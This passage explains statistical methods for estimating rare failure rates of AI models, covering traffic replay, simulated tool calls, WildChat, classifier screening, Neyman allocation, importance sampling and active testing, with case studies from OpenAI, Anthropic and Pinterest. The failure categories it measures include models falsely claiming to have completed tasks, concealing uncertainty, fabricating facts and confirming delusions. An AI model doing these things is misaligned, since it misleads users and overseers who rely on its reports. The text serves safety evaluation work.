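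Even a completed check has sampling error. At a true rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 responses contains about 32 cases, so the "actual" rate has a relative error of about 18%.

### Conversations that never enter the sample

A random sample represents only the traffic the evaluator drew it from. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and the coding agent Codex. They also left out conversations with attached files, because their software couldn't process them.

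These exclusions bias the estimated failure rate if the missing conversations fail at a different rate from the rest. Someone who opts out of data sharing or opens a temporary chat may do so because the subject is sensitive, which could make the excluded conversations riskier. Suppose 30% of the invented population's conversations are unavailable and contain half of the 1,000 failures. The other 7 million conversations contain 500 failures, a rate of 0.71 per 10,000 instead of 1. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 0.71 until it no longer included the true rate.

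Privacy filters can also affect the conversations that remain. OpenAI automatically removes identifying information from conversations before replaying them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but warns that this step may produce false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. The card also notes that its rates describe the model alone. Other safeguards in the product stop some of the bad responses, so users should encounter fewer than the forecast implies.

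Old traffic contains no requests that depend on features the new model will introduce, and few about very recent events. These gaps probably have little effect when the models are similar and only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a large change in what a model can do.

### Replaying agents that use tools

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or modify files, and those files have usually changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the damage the evaluation is meant to predict.

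Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 internal coding tasks by OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

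A simulation could fool a judge but still misstate the failure rate if it leaves out the rare tool error that provokes misbehavior. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks is a more relevant test, and the resulting rates were close to those in the real traffic. The realism score has fallen slightly with newer models. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's internal use, the judge picked the simulated continuation 42.6% of the time.

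Even a large replay yields few severe cases. In 54,218 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 serious flags and GPT-6 Astra had 34, a reduction of about half. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 70%. The sample included only tasks that used at least one tool and whose conversation and files OpenAI could reconstruct, so it may underrepresent work that depends heavily on outside systems.

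### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't use a developer's private logs, but they can replay conversations from public datasets such as WildChat. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymized transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models and compared the results with production rates. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic. The researchers also used the WildChat results to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time.

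That average error is surprisingly small for data two to three years old, but some forecasts missed by much more. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. It found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). An evaluator who forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 from WildChat should therefore allow for a true rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

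The worst errors were in six categories involving agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little that resembles this kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because OpenAI's graders for misaligned behavior read the model's private reasoning, which developers rarely release. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold without that reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one might expect for a behavior defined by the gap between what a model reasons and what it tells the user.

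Public data also allows comparisons between developers, who can't share private logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any response it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, and the rankings from the two methods were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly measure ordinary quality problems rather than rare, severe failures. GPT-5.4 is also an OpenAI model and may have favored models trained under the same policies.

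An outside evaluator can therefore use WildChat to separate common chat failures from rare ones and to notice large differences between models, but not to certify a failure rate. Nobody has published a comparable check against other developers' production traffic, so the size of the error for their models is unknown. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers validate public datasets against their private logs, which would give outsiders a measured error without exposing any user's conversations.

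### Failures too rare to replay

By the rule of three, a behavior needs a rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replays, whether the conversations are private or public. More replays lower this threshold, but they don't help find a failure that depends on a new tool and that no old prefix can trigger.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. With uniform sampling, a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would take about 30 million replays, and measuring its rate to within 10% would take about a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of the simulation could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the bias.

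## Filtering a large pool with a classifier

To avoid grading large numbers of harmless conversations, an evaluator can first score a very large pool of logged or replayed conversations with a method that takes little compute, then grade only those that score above a threshold. The scoring method can be a keyword list, a small trained classifier or a small language model.

### What a filter does to the rate

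Suppose a screening classifier goes through the 10 million conversations of the invented population and passes 100,000 of them, including 800 of the 1,000 failures. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 80%. Among the passing conversations, the failure rate is 800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.8%, which is 80 times the prevalence. In general:

rate among passing cases = prevalence × sensitivity ÷ pass rate

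To estimate the rate in the whole pool, the evaluator multiplies the rate among the examples that passed the filter by the pass rate, here 1%. The result is 0.8 per 10,000, which is 20% too low because this calculation doesn't correct for the cases the classifier missed.

The evaluator chooses the threshold, and the first and last rows of this table show what a stricter and a looser one might do:

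| Conversations passed | Failures among them | Rate among them | Scaled back, per 10,000 | Expected failures in 10,000 rejected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 500 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 950 | 0.095% | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The rate among conversations that pass the classifier varies 26-fold across the rows, even though the model and its users are the same in each, so it can't be interpreted without the pass rate.

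A random 10,000 of the 100,000 passing conversations would contain about 80 failures, for a relative standard error near 11%. Naive sampling would need 800,000 conversations to do as well. But the estimate omits the fifth of failures that the classifier filters out, so the 95% interval, scaled back to the full pool, runs from about 0.63 to 0.97 per 10,000 and excludes the true rate of 1. This bias is already as large as the standard error after about 2,000 graded conversations.

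### Why missed failures are hard to count

The evaluator can check for missed failures by grading a random sample of the rejected conversations. In the invented population, 200 failures remain among 9.9 million rejected conversations, or about 1 in 49,500. A sample of 10,000 would contain 0.2 failures on average and has an 82% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the rule of three still allows for up to 2,970 missed failures, so the evaluator could conclude only that the filter's sensitivity is at least 21%. Estimating the number of missed failures to within 10% would take about 5 million gradings. A better filter leaves fewer failures to find, so the check requires more gradings, as the last column of the table shows. The evaluator can reduce the work by sampling some rejected conversations at higher rates than others and reweighting the results.

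Another approach is to measure sensitivity on a smaller set in which people have labeled everything, but the estimate can be imprecise. *ToxicChat* (2023), a dataset of toxic messages in real conversations with a chatbot, saved about 60% of the labeling work by dropping messages that existing moderation tools confidently scored as harmless. In a fully labeled trial set, this rule would have missed 1 of 48 toxic messages. That suggests a sensitivity of 98%, but the Clopper-Pearson interval allows for missing up to 11% of toxic messages. For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial set would need about 480,000 conversations to contain 48 cases.

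If evaluators generate positive cases to get more of them, they can measure sensitivity only on generated text. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage detector built at Microsoft for eight behaviors that may contribute to psychological harm, such as a chatbot claiming to have emotions. A simple classifier screens each response, and a large language model judges those that pass. The team set the classifier's thresholds to catch at least 90% of the positive cases in a human-labeled development set. On separate test data, the judge alone caught 78% of positive cases and the two stages together caught 76%, so screening reduced sensitivity only slightly.

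Both sets consisted of synthetic conversations. The screen sent 27% of the checks in the test set on to the judge, but only 2.9% of those in WildChat's real conversations. A drop is expected if the behaviors are rarer, so it doesn't prove that the screen missed more in WildChat. Nobody can tell whether it did, because the team's annotators looked only at flagged responses. Akpinar and colleagues say they therefore can't estimate sensitivity or prevalence in such data.

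### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a similar funnel to estimate how often conversations with Anthropic's Claude could undermine users' own beliefs, values or actions. One of their measures is "reality distortion potential", the potential for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs about reality. At the severe level, the model confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information.

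The team drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from one week of consumer traffic in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper of two models, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and passed 110,233, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. It found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 conversations, which is 0.076% of the original sample and about 1% of those that passed the screen.

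Sharma and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals. For a rate of 0.076%, the interval is about 0.072% to 0.081%. It accounts only for random error from sampling that week's traffic, not for cases that the screen discarded or that Opus misrated.

To test the screen, the team ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The screen discarded 78.4% of the conversations, including 12% of those in which Opus found anything moderate or severe. If it also discarded 12% of the severe cases in ordinary traffic, the corrected rate would be about 0.086%, which is above the interval's upper limit.

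The true loss could be larger or smaller. Conversations that users choose to rate differ from ordinary traffic, and 21.6% of them passed the screen, about three times the usual share. The test also treated Opus's ratings as correct, so a case that both models missed didn't count as a loss.

The screen also discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues argue that a model should not empower people who want to do harm. This choice is reasonable, but it affects what the 0.076% measures. The figure is the share of all conversations that were severe cases without malicious intent, so it is no use to an evaluator interested in misuse.

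### Agreement within one level

The test of Opus's ratings is harder to interpret. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales each, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the person exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure counts it as agreement when Opus rates a "moderate" conversation "severe", even though that is a false positive when measuring the severe rate.

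A grader's ratings can all be within one level of the truth and still give the wrong number of severe cases. Suppose the screened conversations include 10,000 moderate cases and 1,000 severe ones. If the grader rates 10% of the moderate cases as severe and 20% of the severe cases as moderate, the severe count is 1,000 + 800 = 1,800, which is 80% too high. If it makes only the second kind of error, the count is 800, which is 20% too low.

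The 74% doesn't show how accurate the 0.076% is either. It averages over all seven scales and all four levels, and the team had deliberately added conversations that an earlier classifier had predicted to be severe. Correcting the 0.076% would require the grader's error rates at the boundary between moderate and severe, measured on a mix of cases like the screened traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the person exactly in 76% of cases, slightly more often than Opus, but came within one level less often (90%). The team chose Opus for its better score on the second measure, which makes sense for a study of broad patterns but is less relevant to a rate that depends on a single boundary.

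The study's own summaries show some of the errors. One scale measures whether users treat the AI as an authority over them. The second most common pattern in the conversations flagged on this scale was the reverse, with users demanding that the AI call them "Master" or act as their servant.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as highly precise. The order of magnitude is probably right for the behavior they defined, since only very large errors would turn 0.076% into 0.76%. The large differences between topics also seem fairly reliable. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The screen may have discarded too many technical conversations, but it would have had to discard most of the relevant ones to create a gap that wide.

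### Harm that doesn't resemble the training data

The cases a filter misses affect the mix of failures as well as the total, because a filter is better at catching the kinds of failure it already covers. Of Model A's 1,000 failures in the invented population, 540 occur in conversations about drug doses and 460 in mental health crises. Suppose the filter catches 800 of these failures, 520 about drug doses and 280 in crises. Crisis failures then make up 35% of the filtered set but 46% of all failures, so a developer who sets priorities from the filtered set will give them too little weight.

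New forms of a behavior are a worse problem because the filter may miss them entirely. If a model update added 300 failures of a kind the filter never passes, the true number would rise from 1,000 to 1,300, but a dashboard built on the filter would still show 800.

Hate speech research offers the best measurements of this effect, because *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used human labels on a random sample, which include the hate that detectors miss. The sample was 240,000 tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four countries, and 0.7% were hateful on average. Reviewing the 1% of tweets that the best public detectors scored highest would have caught only 20–40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Reviewing the top 10% would have caught 70–90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish.

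The first result is partly due to the limit on how many tweets were reviewed. Hate made up almost 1% of tweets, so reviewing 1% of them could find all the hate only if almost every reviewed tweet was hateful. The detectors also date from 2024 or earlier, and a current language model would probably do better.

The pattern in what the detectors missed is more likely to last. Political hate was overrepresented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples. In two-thirds of the samples, it was also less common in academic datasets than in real tweets. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in existing datasets resembled the targets in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labeled data had no significant correlation with performance. These correlations are rough because there were only 12 samples, but they suggest that adding more examples of the kinds of hate already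 in a filter's training data won't help it find other kinds.

### From keyword lists to active learning

Earlier researchers often built abusive-language datasets by searching for keywords, which could severely distort the data. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used set of about 16,000 tweets collected with search terms. Two accounts had written more than 70% of its sexist tweets, many of which were about women as football commentators. A classifier trained on the set learned to associate "football" and "sport" with abuse. When Wiegand and colleagues ran it on 500 random tweets containing those words, it flagged 70% as abusive, although at most 5% were.

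They also compared six datasets and blamed much of the difference in classifier scores on how researchers had sampled the text. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, pointed out that the datasets also came from different websites. To separate the two effects, they sampled posts both at random and by topic from the same two sources. Sampling by topic instead of at random lowered the F1 score for abusive posts (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) by 14 points in one source and 5 in the other. Switching sources changed it by 23 to 32 points. This weakens the comparison between datasets but doesn't affect the football experiment, which tested a single dataset on ordinary tweets.

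Later projects moved away from single keyword lists. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) started from a random sample of tweets and trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets. They kept any tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold, then drew a random subset for labeling. About 14% of the labeled tweets were hateful. The set covered a wider range of hate than earlier ones, and existing detectors did much worse on it. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition on detecting online sexism, also combined several sampling methods, on the grounds that relying on one makes data more prone to bias. Combining filters helps when they miss different things, but all of them can still miss forms of abuse that appear in none of the older datasets.

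Active learning also updates the filter as it finds cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train a moderation classifier when only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm. The classifier scored a large random sample of production data, and human labelers reviewed some cases chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

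In an experiment with three such rounds, about 40% of the cases selected with the classifier contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of randomly selected ones. For individual categories, the rate was 10 to 22 times as high. The random group yields fewer harmful cases, but it is the only one of the three that can reveal harm that the classifier confidently scores low and that supports an estimate of prevalence.

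### When filtering is enough

Filtering works well on its own when the evaluator needs examples rather than a rate. A training set doesn't have to match the deployment distribution, and 800 failures are far more useful for training than the one failure expected in 10,000 random conversations. The evaluator can also use filtering to prove that a failure exists. If the grader is right about all 800, the pool contains at least 0.8 failures per 10,000 conversations.

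Another good use is a regression test, a fixed set of past failures that a developer reruns on each new version to check that old problems haven't returned. A new version can seem better on this test purely by chance. If each of the 800 conversations has an elicitation probability of 5%, even an unchanged model will fail on only about 40 of them on a rerun, which looks like a 95% improvement. The developer can avoid mistaking this for progress by rerunning the old model on the same set and comparing the new model with that result.

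## Sampling risky cases more often and reweighting

The evaluator can remove the bias a filter introduces by giving the conversations the filter rejects a small chance of selection. Every case needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the evaluator weights each failure by one divided by that chance. For example, a failure with a 1 in 60 chance of selection counts as 60 failures.

### Two strata

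The simplest version divides the population into groups, which survey statisticians call strata, and samples each at its own rate. In the invented population, one stratum could be the 100,000 conversations that the screening classifier flags, with 800 failures, and the other the remaining 9.9 million, with 200. The evaluator grades a random sample from each stratum and weights the two observed failure rates by the strata's shares of the population:

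estimate = 0.01 × (rate among flagged) + 0.99 × (rate among unflagged)

Each observed rate is an unbiased estimate for its own stratum, so the total is unbiased however the evaluator splits the grading. The split affects only the variance. If stratum *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of the population, has a failure rate *p*ₕ and receives *n*ₕ labels, then:

variance = Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

Suppose the evaluator can label 10,000 conversations and every label is correct. Naive sampling then has a relative error of 100%. The table shows the results of different splits with this classifier and with a better one that also flags 100,000 conversations but catches 99% of failures.

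| Flagged and unflagged labels | Relative error, 80% caught | Relative error, 99% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 9,900 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,670 and 8,330 | 53% | 27% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 64% | 20% |
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 141% | 33% |

Sampling both strata at the same rate (first row) gains almost nothing. With the weaker classifier, putting 90% of the labels on flagged conversations (last row) gives a worse estimate than ignoring the classifier, because each of the 1,000 labels on unflagged conversations then stands for 9,900 conversations.

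### The optimal split

One more label in stratum *h* reduces the variance by *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / [*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)]. The best split makes this reduction about equal in all strata, since otherwise moving a label from one to another would lower the variance further. Each stratum should therefore get labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, which is about √*p*ₕ for rare failures. This is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. In the invented population, the two products are 0.01 × √0.008 ≈ 0.0009 and 0.99 × √0.00002 ≈ 0.0044, so about a sixth of the labels, or 1,670, should go to flagged conversations.

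The best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the risk. A flagged conversation is about 400 times as likely to be a failure as an unflagged one, so the evaluator should sample it only about 20 times as often.

With the best split, the relative error is approximately:

[√(pass rate × sensitivity) + √((1 − pass rate) × (1 − sensitivity))] / √(*np*)

The denominator gives the error of naive sampling, and the bracket gives the fraction of it that remains. For the classifier that catches 80% of failures, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.44 = 0.53, so 10,000 labels give the same precision as about 35,000 random ones. Most of the remaining error comes from the second term, the missed failures. A classifier with no false positives would still leave an error of √0.2, or 45%, if it missed a fifth of the failures. Catching 99% of them reduces the error to 20%, and naive sampling would need about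 250,000 labels to match that. An evaluator who wants a precise rate should therefore improve the classifier's sensitivity before its false positive rate.

### What one sample shows

The relative error of 53% is an average over many samples. With the optimal split, the evaluator finds about 13 failures among the flagged conversations, each standing for 60 conversations. About 85% of the time, the 8,330 unflagged conversations contain no failures, and the estimate is about 0.8 per 10,000, the same as from the filter alone. The rest of the time, they contain at least one failure, and because each one stands for 1,188 conversations, a single failure raises the estimate to about 2.0. The estimates average out to the true rate of 1 per 10,000, but few of them are close to it.

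When no unflagged failure turns up, the usual standard error is about 28% of the estimate, which is too low because it reflects only the 13 flagged failures. By the rule of three, 8,330 clean labels still allow for up to about 3.6 missed failures per 10,000 conversations, slightly worse than the bound of 3 from 10,000 clean random conversations. Reweighting reduces the typical error, but it can't give a stronger guarantee about the cases the classifier rejects unless the evaluator has other evidence of the classifier's sensitivity.

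### Learning the split from the data

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure. Estimating those rates from a few labeled cases in each stratum can go badly wrong, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman*. If a stratum's first few labels happen to contain no errors, its estimated variance is zero, and a rule that allocates samples by this estimate stops sampling the stratum.

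Morikawa and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. They divided the comments into five equal strata by a text classifier's confidence. The classifier's error rate ranged from 31% in the least confident stratum to 2% in the most confident. They estimated its overall error rate from 2,000 labels. A rule that always allocated labels according to its current variance estimates put 1,506 of them in the least confident stratum, where the optimal number was 703. Its mean squared error was 34 times that of the optimal split. Splitting the labels equally was only 21% worse than the optimal split.

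Their own method draws a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution that is wide when the stratum has few labels. It then gives the next label to the stratum with the largest expected gain under the drawn variances, so a stratum with few labels still has a chance of being chosen. The squared error stayed within about 8% of the optimum. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of labels per stratum, because minimizing the overall error may leave too few labels for a small group that matters for safety.

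The lowest error rate in any of their strata was 2%. Among unflagged conversations in the invented population, the rate is 1 in 49,500, so a sample of several thousand usually contains no failures. The evaluator's prior assumptions would then determine the split. An equal split seems a sensible default because it is close to the optimum with either classifier in the table.

### From strata to continuous scores

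Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the evaluator can give every case its own chance of selection. Suppose the evaluator makes *n* draws from *N* cases, with replacement, and case *j* has probability *q*ⱼ of selection on each draw. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if the case is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimator that Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published in 1943 averages the reweighted outcomes of the sampled cases:

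estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ / (*N* × *q*ᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased. The expected contribution of one draw is the sum over all cases of *q*ⱼ × *y*ⱼ / (*N* × *q*ⱼ). The *q*ⱼ cancels, leaving the number of failures divided by *N*, which is the prevalence. This holds even if the scores are poor, as long as every failure has a nonzero *q*ⱼ.

This is a form of importance sampling, which draws from one distribution, called the proposal distribution, to estimate a quantity under another, the reference distribution. The importance weight of a case is its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the proposal, here (1/*N*)/*q*ⱼ. A later section applies the same idea to a model's outputs.

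The best proposal samples each case in proportion to the square root of its probability of being a failure, the same square root as in Neyman allocation. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive this as part of a method that updates the proposal as labels arrive. In one test, they evaluated a program that matches product records, using data with about 1,000 non-matching pairs for every match. Random sampling and stratified sampling in proportion to stratum size had mean squared errors at least ten times those of methods that favored likely matches. On data with balanced classes, random sampling was competitive.

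### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision, is usually calculated with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

The result is *n* if all the weights *w*ᵢ are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest.

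Effective sample size can mislead when failures are rare. In the invented population, 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of 10,000 under naive sampling, about 8,500 under the optimal split and 5,100 under the equal split. The formula ignores which cases are failures, so naive sampling has the highest effective sample size despite having the largest error. Applying the formula to the failures alone is more informative. Thirteen failures with a weight of 60 and one with a weight of 1,188 have an effective sample size of 2.7. The relative error is about one over the square root of that, or 61%, as if the evaluator had found fewer than three failures in a random sample.

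### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to measure how much content on its platform violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The system measures posted content rather than a model's behavior, but the sampling problem is the same. Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one.

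Each item's chance of selection is proportional to a sampling weight:

sampling weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from the models Pinterest uses to detect violations. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and three settings cover the main options:

| ν | γ | Items that the sample favors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0 | Items with many views |
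| 1 | 1 | Items with many views and high risk scores |

The small constant ε keeps an item selectable even if its score is close to zero. New items may not have a score yet, so the system substitutes a value such as the day's median. Without these two provisions, a new kind of violation that no model had scored could never enter the sample.

Pinterest uses the third setting in production. To get its estimate, it divides each sampled item's views by the item's chance of selection, then calculates the violating items' share of the total. The chance of selection is itself proportional to views, so views cancel and each item counts in proportion to 1/(score + ε). A violating item with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

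In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6, 11 and 11, compared with sampling by views alone. The number of labels needed probably falls by a smaller factor. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with 10,000 labels and a prevalence of about 0.5%, adding the score nearly quadrupled the share of violations and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling by views alone would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow.

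In the simulation, increasing the score's influence by raising γ from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by about a further 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the number of labels, and a few low-scoring violations with enormous weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

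A score can also become less accurate as content changes. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much worse at separating violations from other content, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became 63% wider. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator divides by each item's actual chance of being sampled, so a bad score wastes labels on harmless items without changing the expected result. The effective sample size barely changed as the score got worse, but the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations.

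When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it computes the estimate once with the old scores and once with the new ones, then checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error. Other evaluators could easily copy this test. It can't detect mistakes by the language model that labels the sampled items, and reweighting doesn't correct them.

### Active testing of language models

In active testing, a second model, the surrogate, predicts where the target model is likely to be wrong, and the evaluator mainly labels those cases. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each new label, which takes a lot of compute with large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labeled examples in the surrogate's prompt and left the surrogate unchanged as new labels came in.

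Their estimator also corrects for drawing without replacement. If the pool has *N* items, the budget is *M* labels, and the item drawn at step *m* had probability *q* of selection at that step, its weight is:

1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1]

When all remaining items are equally likely, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1), the last bracket is zero and the weight is 1.

On four text-classification tasks, with up to 400 labeled examples, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need roughly 50% more labels to match that. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target model with 70 billion.

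Results are weaker when models write free-form answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same estimator to such answers and found that it did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the target. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, and when one was, its large weight dominated the estimate.

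Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with five strata, based on how much ten answers from the surrogate differed in meaning. They allocated labels in proportion to each stratum's size times (√(*c*(1 − *c*)) + 0.75), where *c* measures how consistent the surrogate's answers were. This reached the same precision as random sampling with 15–28% fewer labels. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the method never samples one stratum more than about 1.7 times as heavily as another, apart from rounding. This limits both the method's possible gain and the damage a bad surrogate can do.

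These savings are small partly because errors on the benchmarks are common, so random sampling already finds plenty. Rare failures leave more room for improvement, but the surrogate has to detect them. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's predictions both to choose which cases to label and to compute the estimate. The labels correct the predictions instead of replacing them, which lowers the variance without adding bias. The paper reports better estimates than existing methods on numerical prediction and image classification, though neither task resembles a search for rare harmful conversations. Using predictions in the estimate would probably help little if they miss the same failures as the sampling score.

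### Learning where failures concentrate

Classifiers and surrogates supply a risk score before the evaluation begins. Kim and colleagues instead use the failures found during evaluation to learn where to sample. Their mathematics problems have blanks for names and numbers, and the reference distribution makes every combination of values equally likely. Because failures cluster on a few values, Kim and colleagues only have to learn which ones the proposal distribution should favor.

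They use the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model and keep the ones it fails.
3. For each blank, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, using importance weights to undo the current sampling.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way toward those frequencies, and repeat for ten rounds.
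5. Mix the result with the original distribution, draw the remaining problems and compute the weighted failure rate.

The mixing in the last step is called defensive sampling. If 10% of the proposal comes from the original distribution, every problem remains at least a tenth as likely as before, so no importance weight can exceed 10. Without this limit, a failure involving an unusual value could have a very large weight.

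Kim and colleagues tested three small models on nine problem templates. To remove random slips, they ran each model several times per problem and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many problems as their method to produce an equally narrow interval. Most of the reductions were more than twofold, but in some cases the method saved almost nothing.

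The best result depends heavily on the number of answers in the majority vote. The saving was 156-fold with 16 answers per problem, 2.75-fold with eight and only 1.06-fold with four. Adding votes removes chance failures and leaves those caused by particular inputs. A harmful response that appears once in a thousand attempts at the same prompt would disappear in such a vote, so these savings are weak evidence of how the method would perform on rare outputs.

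The reported savings may also be optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes and reported the most efficient combinations whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. An evaluator of a new model couldn't check this, because they wouldn't know the true rate. The title refers to "five-nines" reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the lowest rate they estimated from observed failures was about 17 in 100,000. The comparison left out several combinations of model and template that produced no failures in about 100,000 problems. The method can't improve its proposal until it finds a first failure.

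For safety testing, the main obstacle is that real conversations don't come from a template with a list of blanks, which is what makes the probability of every input easy to calculate. An evaluator could write templates for risky requests and learn which details cause failures, but the resulting failure rate would apply to the templates rather than to real traffic.

### Signs that the weights have failed

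Reweighting can produce an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. The easiest problem to spot is a few large weights. The evaluator can list each failure's share of the estimate, and if one or two account for most of it, the result depends on whether those cases happened to enter the sample. Pinterest's system automatically flags days when this happens, and when an estimate moves enough to trigger an alert, experts review the most influential violations before accepting the change.

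Large weights also magnify labeling mistakes. In the invented population, wrongly marking one harmless unflagged conversation as a failure adds about 1.2 per 10,000 to the estimate, which is more than the true rate. Berrada and colleagues had a similar problem on a sentiment dataset, where active testing failed for one pairing of surrogate and target. The problem disappeared when they removed the 136 items on which the target had the highest loss, about two-thirds of which were mislabeled.

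Cases with no chance of selection are harder to notice because they never appear in the sample. If an evaluator never samples conversations below some score, reweighting can't account for the failures among them. One check is to weight every sampled case, whether or not it is a failure, by the number of cases it represents, then add up the weights. The total should be close to an independent count of the population. If it is consistently 5% too low, about 5% of the cases probably had no chance of selection. This check misses any cases that the count also leaves out, such as deleted chats or those of users who opted out.

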